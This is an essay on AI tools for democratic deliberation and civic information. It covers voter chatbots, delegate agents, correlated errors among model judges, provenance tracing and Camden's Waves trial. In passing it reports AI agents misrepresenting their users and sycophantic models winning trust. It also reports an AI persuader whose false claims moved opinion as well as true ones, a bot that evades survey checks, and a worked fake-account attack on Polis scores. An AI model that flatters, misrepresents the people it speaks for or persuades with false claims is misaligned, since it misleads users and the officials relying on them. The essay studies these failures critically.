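CivicChats is a chatbot for Americans voting on ballot measures. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes its three modes. One answers questions about a measure, another argues against the user's position, and the third asks what values lie behind that position and what would change their mind. Users can record how they intend to vote and update their choice as they go.

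The developers built CivicEval, a set of criteria for checking whether the chatbot is even-handed and avoids flattery. They have not yet established whether the chatbot helps voters. A preregistered study under way compares the three modes with alternatives that do not use a chatbot, measuring how well people understand a ballot measure and justify their votes.

Researchers have already tested a simpler AI voter guide that relies on the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 elections. Voters who used the guide reported a closer match between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates than those who used their usual sources. This suggests that showing people evidence can help them act on their own values, though the match was self-reported.

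*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) lets people practise writing a policy that their opponents could accept. The researchers used an AI to interview 90 people about the minimum wage and the hiring of foreign workers. A user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts from the transcripts how strongly each of the 90 would support it. The user can click on one of them, listen to about a minute of that person's recorded reasons, and revise the draft.

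The researchers tested it on 44 students, some of whom saw only the predicted support, without the recordings. Those with the recordings rated their understanding of other people higher (5.60 versus 4.72), and their drafts acknowledged opposing views more often. The differences in interest, problem-solving and several other measures could have been due to chance.

Both groups ended with predicted support of about 70% to 75%, so a test that measured only support would have missed the difference between them. One student without the recordings admitted trying to "convolute the statement" to raise the score, and Connor found similar vagueness in Claude's consensus statements. The support predictions may also be unreliable. They matched the interviewees' original positions 82% of the time, but Ravi and colleagues did not check them against the interviewees' opinions of the new drafts.

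### The case for keeping people as judges

CivicChats and Agora leave the conclusion to the user, as Enríquez and colleagues think all AI for public deliberation should. They propose four principles:

- preserve people's agency and autonomy;
- encourage mutual respect;
- promote equality and inclusiveness;
- augment active citizenship and do not substitute for it.

Enríquez and colleagues argue that deliberation can make people more empathetic, change what they want and give them practice in justifying decisions to one another, but only if they take part. An AI should therefore make information easier to get without trying to spare people the slow work of understanding their opponents. People who let an AI form their opinions may also become less able to reason independently. As safeguards, the researchers suggest making AI help optional and having the AI offer several options, because a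 single recommendation tends to become the starting point for everyone's thinking.

They also distinguish between discovering a consensus among positions that people have written and generating a new one. By this standard, Polis is safer because it does the first, while the Habermas Machine does the second. The distinction is useful but not sharp, because the Habermas Machine works from what its members write, and Polis's moderators decide which statements people can vote on.

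*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a division of labour in which AI maps opinions and drafts candidate statements, and people can veto them. Anyone can also challenge a clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times a round, with extra challenges for members of small groups. Nobody has tested this plan, and its safeguards depend on people taking the trouble to read and object.

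### The case for delegation

Spending half an hour on each of 100 local questions a year would take a resident 50 hours, more than most people would give. The platform *Habermolt* lets AI agents deliberate instead. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It periodically looks through the open discussions and joins any for which it judges that it has enough information. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may write one of its own.

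The fair alternative to compare with an AI representative is often no representation at all, since most residents would not have taken part. Societies already delegate most political work to elected representatives for the same reason. Delegation would also let people focus on the questions they care about most.

This works only if the agents represent their users accurately. *Habermolt* measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may have been expressing the language model's views more than their users', but the interview group had only 33 opinions, and people who were interviewed may have differed from those who were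 not. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

Users can edit everything their agents write, and a weekly email invites them to check it. Only eight of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the opinions were so similar that the agents probably did not represent all of these users well. Like the official's signature on the stall applications, the right to edit gives people real control only if they use it or would notice a reason to use it.

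Misrepresenting people can also be worse than not hearing from them, because a council can see when turnout is low. If it receives 5,000 opinions from AI agents that misstate residents' views, it could believe it has heard from the whole town. *Habermolt* itself warns that unfaithful agents could distort collective decisions while making participation look broad.

### Whether taking part changes people

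Enríquez and colleagues' disagreement with supporters of delegation depends partly on what deliberation is for. An accurate representative could deliberate on people's behalf if the purpose is to reach a good decision that reflects their existing views. But if deliberation matters because it changes those who take part, a representative cannot take their place, because a shopkeeper who sends an agent to listen to the residents' agents, for example, does not hear from the neighbours directly.

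Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which people who deliberated learned more about the issues, took more moderate positions and felt less hostile towards opponents. The reflection experiment also suggests that discussion changes people. Opinions within the groups moved closer together in all three conditions, and most of the survey differences between the conditions had disappeared by the end. However, the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the discussion.

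The AI mainly affected when people changed their minds. Between the start of the experiment and the end of the discussion, opinions shifted by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, whether people had talked to the AI, written alone or watched the video. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30.1% of those who talked to the AI changed their rating, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video. Since the video was unrelated and gave people no reason to reconsider, much of what looks like a change of mind may be people answering the same question slightly differently the second time.

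Li and colleagues do not treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself, because it could come from careful reflection or from an AI steering people. They found that opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which is some evidence against steering. Deliberation can also be valuable without changing anyone's opinion, if people on the losing side understand the reasons for the decision.

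An accurate representative may therefore be good enough for many routine questions, and residents could keep their own time for disputes with neighbours. *Habermolt* acknowledges that it is not yet clear whether people learn anything from reading what their agents concluded. Even a faithful agent argues from what its user thought before the discussion, and some users would have changed their minds if they had been there. The agent could ask them to reconsider as the arguments developed, but this would take up the attention that delegation was meant to save.

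## Checking claims that users cannot check for themselves

A resident can read what an AI agent wrote on her behalf and tell whether she agrees with it. She has no such test for the claim that closing the High Street would cost forty shops 2% of their trade each, since nobody in the town can see a loss spread that thinly. Any tool that reveals hidden facts runs into this difficulty:

1. The tool is useful because it reports what its user cannot see.
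2. What she cannot see, she cannot check directly.
3. So where the tool is most useful, her trust in it must rest on something other than a direct check.

The second premise applies to some claims more than others. If a program suggests a bargain over the kerb, the shopkeepers and residents can test it by saying whether they accept it. A real pattern in last year's records should turn up again in this year's. Warnings are harder to test. The harm may take decades to appear, and if the council drops its plan because of a warning, nobody will find out whether it was right.

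### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a planning ministry runs 1,000 proposals through a warning tool, and 20 of them have a serious hidden effect. The tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right. As in a search through thousands of clusters, harmless cases are so much more common that even a modest error rate produces more false results than true ones.

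The tool's result is more informative when it does not flag a proposal. Only 2 of the 884 proposals it passes have a hidden effect, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all proposals.

The ministry might buy two more tools of the same quality and act only when all three raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, all three will catch 0.9³ × 20 ≈ 14.6 of the harmful proposals on average and wrongly flag 0.1³ × 980 ≈ 1 of the others. About 94% of the joint alarms will be right, although the ministry will miss about five harmful proposals instead of two. If the tools share all their errors, the ministry will get the same 116 alarms as before, and 16% will be right.

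| Correlation between the tools' errors | Correct joint alarms | False joint alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 14.6 | 1.0 | 94% |
| 0.21 | 15.3 | 21.4 | 42% |
| 0.56 | 16.5 | 55.3 | 23% |
| 1 (identical) | 18.0 | 98.0 | 16% |

The middle rows assume that the tools all give the same verdict on a fraction of proposals equal to the correlation, and judge the rest independently. Even a correlation of 0.21 removes more than half of the benefit. The ministry would do better to find a single tool that wrongly flags 1% of harmless proposals instead of 10%, because 65% of that tool's alarms would be correct.

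### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models as judges that chose the better of two answers. Five small open models, each given two different prompts, formed a panel of ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

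A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would supply as much information as *n* real ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For the three leading models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models that estimated unknown quantities, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

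Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

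When models share mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. However, a user can choose the best model only if somebody has tested the models against known answers.

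Some measurements exaggerate how similar models' errors are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because the models all faced the same outcomes, their errors could correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. For example, if two forecasters each tossed a coin to choose between 40% and 60% on questions that were themselves toss-ups, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. A faulty answer key can also exaggerate the similarity. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all or nearly all of 37 models got wrong, and found that some of the apparent agreement came from flawed questions.

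Agreement among AI models is better evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve each problem separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by one of them. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, this method chose a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among the 12. Models that make mistakes in mathematics tend to give different wrong answers. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to these problems, but they did so on 3% of a set of graduate science questions and 14% of a broader set of multiple-choice questions.

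An alarm is a yes-or-no answer, so tools that are wrong about a proposal all give the same wrong answer. The ministry could learn more from its three tools by asking each to name the harm and explain how it would happen. If they all independently describe lunchtime traffic on the road past the school, their agreement is stronger evidence than three bare alarms, though they could still share the same error.

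It is less clear how similar models are when a question has no right answer, such as what might go wrong with a plan. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly produced versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and found the river in 80.5% of answers, along with a range of less common metaphors. They note that the original study had no human answers for comparison, and that its threshold for similarity counted many pairs of different ideas as alike. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. A council that asks several models for possible harms should therefore not assume that a harm missing from every list is unlikely.

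### Records of past accuracy

Users learn little from counting verdicts, so they need other grounds for trust. The most familiar is a record of the tool's past answers to questions whose outcomes are now known. Such records work well for forecasts about the next few months, which anyone can score, but they build up slowly for rare harms. A town that considers 100 proposals a year would see about two with a serious hidden effect. After 25 years its tool would have faced 50 such proposals, and a tool that misses 6% of them would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 50. Towns could pool their results to shorten the wait, but they would still not find out what the plans they dropped would have done, and few people would look for hidden harm in the plans the tool had passed.

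Forethought has sketched a "reliability tracking" tool that would compile such records for public figures and organisations. The tool would collect a person's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources and the predictions with later events, check whether the person kept the promises, and rate each type separately. For a vague statement, it would average over the plausible interpretations. It would also note who deletes old claims and who makes interesting ones, since a score based only on accuracy rewards people for saying nothing risky. Forethought estimates that one person's record would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars.

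If a language model scores the answers, its own mistakes affect the ratings. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their answers correct whenever they made the same mistakes it did. A record of an AI's accuracy therefore needs reference answers from a source other than the model doing the grading.

Finnveden expects there will be too few settled questions to train models on forecasts more than a year ahead. He suggests finding out which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts over 1 to 12 months, then relying on them for longer periods. He also suggests training a capable model only on data more than 30 years old, then asking it about the years since. Developers would have to exclude all later text, which is hard because websites often revise old articles without changing the date.

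### Tracing a claim to its source

*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and what it is based on. In Forethought's design for tracing provenance, readers can tap a claim to see the chain of citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions and a reliability score for each link. To build the chain, a program splits documents into individual claims, follows their citations and checks for circular citations. The program can treat AI output that gives no sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to audit.

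Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors may accumulate as the tool applies language models repeatedly. If it reads each link correctly 95% of the time, it will get a chain of ten links right only about 60% of the time. Even a perfect chain shows only what a claim is based on, not evidence that the tool missed or that nobody collected.

For provenance to help, people also have to check the sources. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with help from an AI and could open the documents it had used. Most named these documents as their most useful source, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. But people who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while the others were more likely to use the documents. Provenance may therefore give the least protection to people who rely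 heavily on AI, although they need it most.

An explanation is a poor substitute for the documents. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Users rated the model's own reasoning least helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer, and preferred an explanation a model generated independently of that reasoning. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse users became at spotting wrong answers.

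### Cases with known answers

The ministry could mix into its 1,000 proposals some old ones from other places whose effects are already known. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases, it could estimate how many harms each tool misses, how many false alarms it raises and whether all three fail on the same cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend such a small trusted set, and used 100 human-labelled examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes. On eight outside collections of factual claims, the procedure always chose a plain majority vote, so the set served as a safeguard there but did not improve on voting.

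These tests have two weaknesses. As in forecasting tests on past events, the model's training data may include how the old proposals turned out. And the ministry can plant only harms that somebody already understands. In 1930, it could have tested whether a tool would identify a refrigerant as poisonous, but not whether it would identify damage to the ozone layer.

Finnveden also proposes testing the users. One team would make an AI as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would check whether the people it advised noticed. If those people made terrible forecasts, they should assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead them in real decisions.

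Some tests of honesty work even when nobody knows the right answer. In Forethought's "flip tests", an evaluator asks the same question twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as which company stands to gain. A council could describe the High Street plan first as the user's own idea and then as a rival's. If the tool reports more hidden costs for the rival's plan, the council has found a bias without knowing the true costs. The test would miss any error that appears in both answers.

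Forethought would publish the results in league tables, alongside tests of whether a model's stated probabilities match how often events happen. It also proposes a "pedantic mode", where a model avoids any sentence that a careful reader could take as false. An evaluator would list every claim that such a reader might find in an answer and check each against sources. This would catch misleading phrases, but not false claims that the sources don't cover.

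### Models that argue against each other

A council could have one model defend a warning and another attack it, an arrangement AI safety researchers call *debate*. If the defender claims that 400 extra cars would pass the school, its opponent can object that the figure is based on a count from a market day, and a councillor can check the date. She has to judge only that point, which is easier than predicting the traffic herself.

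Debate could bring out correct answers that a majority vote discards. In the test on Colombian law, a lone model with the right answer was outvoted, but in a debate it could have quoted the statute. However, if both sides miss the same thing, neither will mention it, and the models' correlated errors suggest that this would happen often. An audience may also favour whichever side makes more points. Strict word limits would help, as would requiring every objection to cite something the council can look up.

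### Parts that people can check

When nobody can check a whole claim, different people may still be able to check parts of it. No doctor can see that a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, but each can tell whether a register of cases describes her own patients correctly. If a tenth of the cases were invented and 30 doctors each checked one at random, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one invented case. Doctors could also expose omissions by looking for their own cases in the register.

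The same approach works for Braess's shortcut. Drivers can time the narrow and wide roads, the authorities can count the cars, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. These checks can give people good reason to believe that closing the shortcut would save everyone 15 minutes, even though nobody has seen it closed.

Finnveden hopes that people will learn to doubt unsupported AI statements but believe those backed by a step-by-step argument when they have checked some of the steps themselves. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and one is false. A councillor who checks five has a 25% chance of finding it. If 50 residents each check one step at random, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds it.

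Every step in an argument can be true and the conclusion still false if the argument leaves something out. A report might contain correct traffic counts and measurements of the road past the school but omit that children cross it at lunchtime. Some steps, such as the claim that a third of drivers would divert, are as hard to check as the whole argument. The doctors can confirm how many patients fell ill, but that does not show that the drug was the cause. Splitting a claim into steps therefore works better when the claim is a sum of local facts than when it depends on how people will react.

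### When a false claim feels like insight

Forethought expects that AI will eventually make good tools cheap to build, and that the hard part will then be getting people to trust the right ones and keeping the tools accurate on questions where accuracy is hard to verify. Developers who use AI to judge a tool's answers also have to make sure that the judge's subtle errors shrink from one generation of tools to the next. Forethought's prediction is plausible because people can't reliably tell a good tool from a bad one by whether they feel they have learned something.

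The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

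| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with non-political chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

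In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than those who had a non-political chat, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

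Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners who heard more false claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as those who heard more true ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. That decline would not help a council that votes the next morning. The AIs in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which an honest briefing tool would not have. But a briefing that lists 37 considerations within seconds also gives its reader more than she can check, and she may feel well informed whether or not they are true.

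A bad tool can also win trust through flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people trusted a model's competence and integrity more when it sided with them. Some users notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions among ChatGPT users and found that about 1.3% complained that they could no longer trust its feedback because it would endorse any position. About 10% expressed positive feelings about such behaviour.

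By the ministry's figures, a proposal's risk of a serious hidden effect falls from 2% to about 0.2% when the honest tool passes it. If a flattering tool passes everything its user hopes to do, the risk stays at 2%. The user may still prefer the flattering tool because it never gives her bad news.

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can also lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* summarises three forms of the problem. In the illusion of depth, people mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. In the illusion of breadth, they concentrate on questions that AI can test and overlook others. In the illusion of objectivity, they forget that the tool has a particular standpoint. Messeri and Crockett fear that science will "produce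 more but understand less" as a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest.

Their article is a warning based on argument, but experiments support part of it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people felt they knew how a zip or a bicycle worked until somebody asked them to explain it in detail. In a later study by Chromik and colleagues, people who had read explanations of an AI's behaviour felt they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations from a language model raised users' sense of understanding and their trust. It measured how well users thought they understood, so they may have understood less than they believed.

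These studies suggest that a councillor could check her understanding before the council votes. She could put the report away, explain to a colleague how the closure would send cars past the school, and predict what would happen if the school road became one-way. If she can't, she has learned the tool's conclusion but not its reasons. The argument may still be wrong even if she understands it well enough to do both.

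### The same problem with human experts

Defenders of AI tools can fairly say that people have always relied on others for knowledge they cannot verify. Patients cannot check most of what their doctors tell them, and voters in 1922 could not have checked Lippmann's statisticians. Human experts also have many of the same weaknesses as AI tools. The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for a human inspector, doctors who trained from the same textbooks share mistakes, and listeners are often poor at spotting an expert's errors. Being unable to check a claim is therefore not enough reason to reject it.

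An AI is in some ways easier to examine than a human expert. An evaluator can ask a model the same question 1,000 times with one detail changed, whereas a doctor would remember being asked before. Researchers can also control what text a model is given and test it on thousands of planted cases at little cost.

Some of the usual reasons for trusting experts do not apply to AI tools. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask another doctor who has treated different people. If two AI tools run on the same model, the second opinion repeats much of the first, and even tools from different companies share many errors. A mistake in a widely used model also affects more people than one doctor's mistaken belief, because it reaches everyone who asks the model the same question.

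A doctor's record also stays relevant for longer than a model's, because doctors change slowly. Developers replace models every few months, and a new version may fail where the old one succeeded, so the ministry would have to rerun its planted cases after every update.

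## Who runs the tool, who is counted and who answers for it

A ministry can use planted cases to show that its tool is accurate, but even an accurate tool gives power to whoever controls it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word *legibility* for how easily a central government can understand its society. Officials made societies more legible by giving people permanent surnames, standardising weights and measures, and drawing up land registers, because tax collectors could not work with so many different local customs.

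Scott's best-known example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where officials in the late 18th century began to record forests as volumes of timber. Their tables left out the fodder, berries and medicinal plants that villagers gathered there. Foresters then replanted the woods to match the tables, with rows of same-age Norway spruce. The first generation grew well, but later ones yielded less, partly because the new forests lacked the undergrowth and dead wood that had kept the soil fertile. A council could make a similar mistake if it sorted residents' complaints into clusters and then funded only the services those clusters covered.

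Even an accurate overview can do harm. In 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office mapped where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten people. Scott points out that the same information could have helped someone feed those people as easily as deport them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly describes computing as both a support for democratic knowledge and a sophisticated instrument of coercion.

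One reply is that an overview open to everyone can restrain the powerful. The infant mortality figures in Lippmann's example let voters compare their officials with those elsewhere. Scott's argument is consistent with this reply. He thought the worst state projects required legibility, planners with excessive faith in their own designs, a government willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. A public that can see what its government is doing is better able to resist.

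Making an overview public restrains the powerful mainly when it shows what they do. Anyone can use a public map of council spending to question the council. A public map of unlicensed market stalls is equally open, but it helps the inspectors more than the stallholders.

### No view from nowhere

*Standpoint theory*, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. A hospital cleaner may know which wards run short of staff at night, while the director sees only the rota. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway attacked the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She also warned against assuming that people with little power see without distortion. She argued that a partial view can still be objective if those who hold it acknowledge their own position and answer for what they claim.

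For a designer, this means publishing who asked the question, whom they asked and how they chose the categories, and showing the draft to people in other positions before finishing it. The London borough of Camden did this in a project on adult social care, the help that councils arrange for people who are ill, disabled or frail. Residents said what would matter most to them, and staff grouped the answers into ten themes. As Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports, local charities then objected that the results gave too little weight to prevention and early support. The council noticed that residents had hardly mentioned its legal duty to protect vulnerable adults from abuse and neglect.

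Designers' ideas about democracy are also part of their standpoint. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, some reformers see deliberation as a neat solution when citizens disagree about what is true. A designer who shares this view will probably count agreement as success and a minority that keeps disagreeing as a fault.

### Who chooses the question

Somebody decides what to ask with a tool of this kind, whose answers count, who can see the result and who must respond to it. Anthropic controlled all four decisions when it interviewed its own users, even though it had a commercial interest in the answers.

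In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) published a survey of the American public, including people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that figure, but it still chose the questions and how to count the answers. It asked people to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, but let them flag any number of 20 possible harms. It counted anyone at least "somewhat worried" as worried. Under these rules, 48% hoped that AI would cure diseases and 64% feared job losses. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable, though a headline writer could easily put them side by side.

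Control was more divided in Camden. Demos, a think tank, led the project with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. It was the first trial of Waves, Demos's model for large-scale public participation. The council chose the subject and Demos chose the software. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that the council had no say in which products to try, although using Google's technology was not a condition of the grant. The council was also not the data controller, the body legally responsible for how a project uses personal data. A resident with a complaint might therefore have struggled to find out where to send it.

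Such arrangements are likely to be common, because the organisations with the most money and technical skill run the projects. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, found that projects led by governments or technology companies tend to have better access to resources.

### Whose answers count

A study of AI users alone can understate how much people worry about job losses. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day had this worry, compared with 70% of those who never used it.

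More than 1,200 Camden residents took part in the first phase of Waves, in autumn 2025. About 59% had never taken part in a council decision before, which suggests the campaign reached beyond the usual volunteers. But 67% were women and 29% men, even though the council made a special effort to reach men.

For the second phase, the Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery, invited 50 of the nearly 800 first-phase participants who had expressed interest, choosing a group that roughly matched the borough's population. A lottery like this can balance age and ethnicity, but it can't include people who never volunteer. Of the 50, 41 attended, and 30 of those came back for the final phase. Going by the published percentages, the number of Asian panellists fell from about seven to four and the number of Black panellists from about five to three. With so few panellists from each group,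 losing two or three can remove much of a group's voice.

### Fake participants

The first phase of Waves used an open link with no sign-in, and participants could enter a prize draw for £1,000. There is no sign that anyone abused this, but an open link makes it easy for one person to answer many times.

People faked public comments by the million before language models were in wide use. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet providers. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million.

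Language models make fake respondents more varied and so harder to spot. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents and cost about five cents per survey. The study tested what is possible, so it doesn't show how many fake respondents real surveys contain.

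Software that looks for cross-group agreement is open to a more precise attack. In the earlier Polis example, 52 of 80 people in one group and 14 of 20 in the other supported statement Y, giving it a score of 0.44. If an attacker adds 20 accounts that reject Y but otherwise vote like the larger group, the software places them in that group and Y's score falls to 0.35. If the accounts imitate the smaller group instead, the score falls to 0.23. The rule that protects small groups therefore also lets an attacker lower a score with fewer accounts by targeting a small group.

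An AI-written comment can still come from a real person. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) describes political players and advocacy groups using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. He regards this as a threat to democracy, but the same help with drafting could let a resident who writes poor English make a good argument. Anyone counting comments should check that each comes from a real, eligible person who has submitted only one.

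Organisers have several defences:

- They can invite people by lottery from a list of addresses, so that an attacker has no way to volunteer.
- They can verify identity, although this may turn away people without documents or those who are afraid to criticise the council by name.
- They can contact a random sample of participants to confirm that they exist, much as doctors could spot-check the cases in a register.
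- They can treat comments as a source of reasons instead of votes, since a thousand copies of an argument are no stronger than one.

The last defence fails if an AI summary reports how many people raised each point, because officials will then be counting heads again.

### Who sees the result

A tool that finds agreements can serve people who want to cheat everyone else, and the software may do the same thing for them as it does for people cooperating honestly. In a Forethought podcast, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether coordination tools are more likely to enable healthy cooperation or collusion.

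Suppose three companies provide home care for a council. Each could bid £21 an hour, but a program interviews them in private and finds that all three would accept a deal to bid £26 and share out the contracts. If the council buys 200,000 hours a year, it pays an extra £1 million. The same program could also have found that the companies would save money by sharing night staff. The companies would approve of either deal, so we can't use their approval to tell the two apart. In the price deal, though, the companies gain at the expense of the council, which had no part in the talks.

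In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, alleging that the software used confidential data they had supplied. RealPage denied wrongdoing. In 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement that would restrict its use of such data.

Publishing every agreement would expose the price deal, but publishing the negotiations too would ruin honest bargaining. The shopkeepers and residents in the kerb dispute, for example, needed to tell a mediator privately what they would accept. A sensible rule is to keep each side's valuations secret but publish the final deal and the names of those who made it before it takes effect, so that the people who would lose from it can object.

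### What the technology did in Camden

The 41 panellists heard from experts on Zoom, then moved to the online platform PSi for audio discussions in small groups without facilitators. In *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, Demos reports that panellists bonded and liked the sessions. Starting with cameras on was important because it let people remember one another when they later had only audio. Several would have preferred to see each other throughout.

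Some groups sat in silence at first, though they improved with practice. In each session, between 83% and 93% of panellists agreed they'd had the chance to share their views. But one panellist said that two others had "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Demos was assessing its own project, and the panellists who found it hardest to speak may also have been the least likely to complain.

The council was less satisfied and judged PSi unfit for its purpose, because the discussions still needed some human facilitation and staff had to check the AI's analysis by hand. The panel used PSi to rank 71 ideas for improving care, in four rounds of about ten minutes. A group that tried to cover every idea would have had about 34 seconds for each. The council concluded that the ranking "lacked sufficient rigor".

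Other AI features contributed little. Camden did not use the first-phase software's predictions of how residents would vote, because the supplier had left technical questions unresolved. Hardly anyone tried KnowMore, a chatbot that answered questions from a set of trusted documents. For the last phase, the council went back to Zoom, where the panel wrote a list of expectations for individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. These expectations received between 83% and 97% support.

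The trial offers little support for Demos's claim, made in January 2026 before the final phase, that AI-powered technology can help scale public deliberation. It shows that a council can hear from over 1,200 people online and then hold a good discussion among 30, but the discussion that produced the strongest agreement used ordinary video calls.

### Who has to respond

Camden Council (2025) promised at the launch that AI would give "thousands of residents the chance to shape decisions" about care. More than 1,500 took part. The paper that accompanied the findings to the council's Cabinet on 6 July 2026 asked it to note them rather than make a formal decision. According to Open Council Network's *Cabinet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting, the Cabinet noted the findings, agreed to promote them nationally and recommended a themed debate in the full council.

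Camden Council set dates for some of its commitments. It planned to start improving its information and advice in summer 2026, report back to participants and send the findings to a national commission that autumn, and approve a new care strategy in 2027. A week after the Cabinet meeting, the council invited its scrutiny committee, in a paper, to choose which of these steps to revisit.

The panel's top-ranked idea, that the council bring more care in-house, isn't on the list of next steps. The council had good reason to distrust that ranking, and it has promised to review residents' ideas for feasibility. But it set no date for reporting its decision on each one, so residents may never learn whether it rejected the in-house care idea or forgot it.

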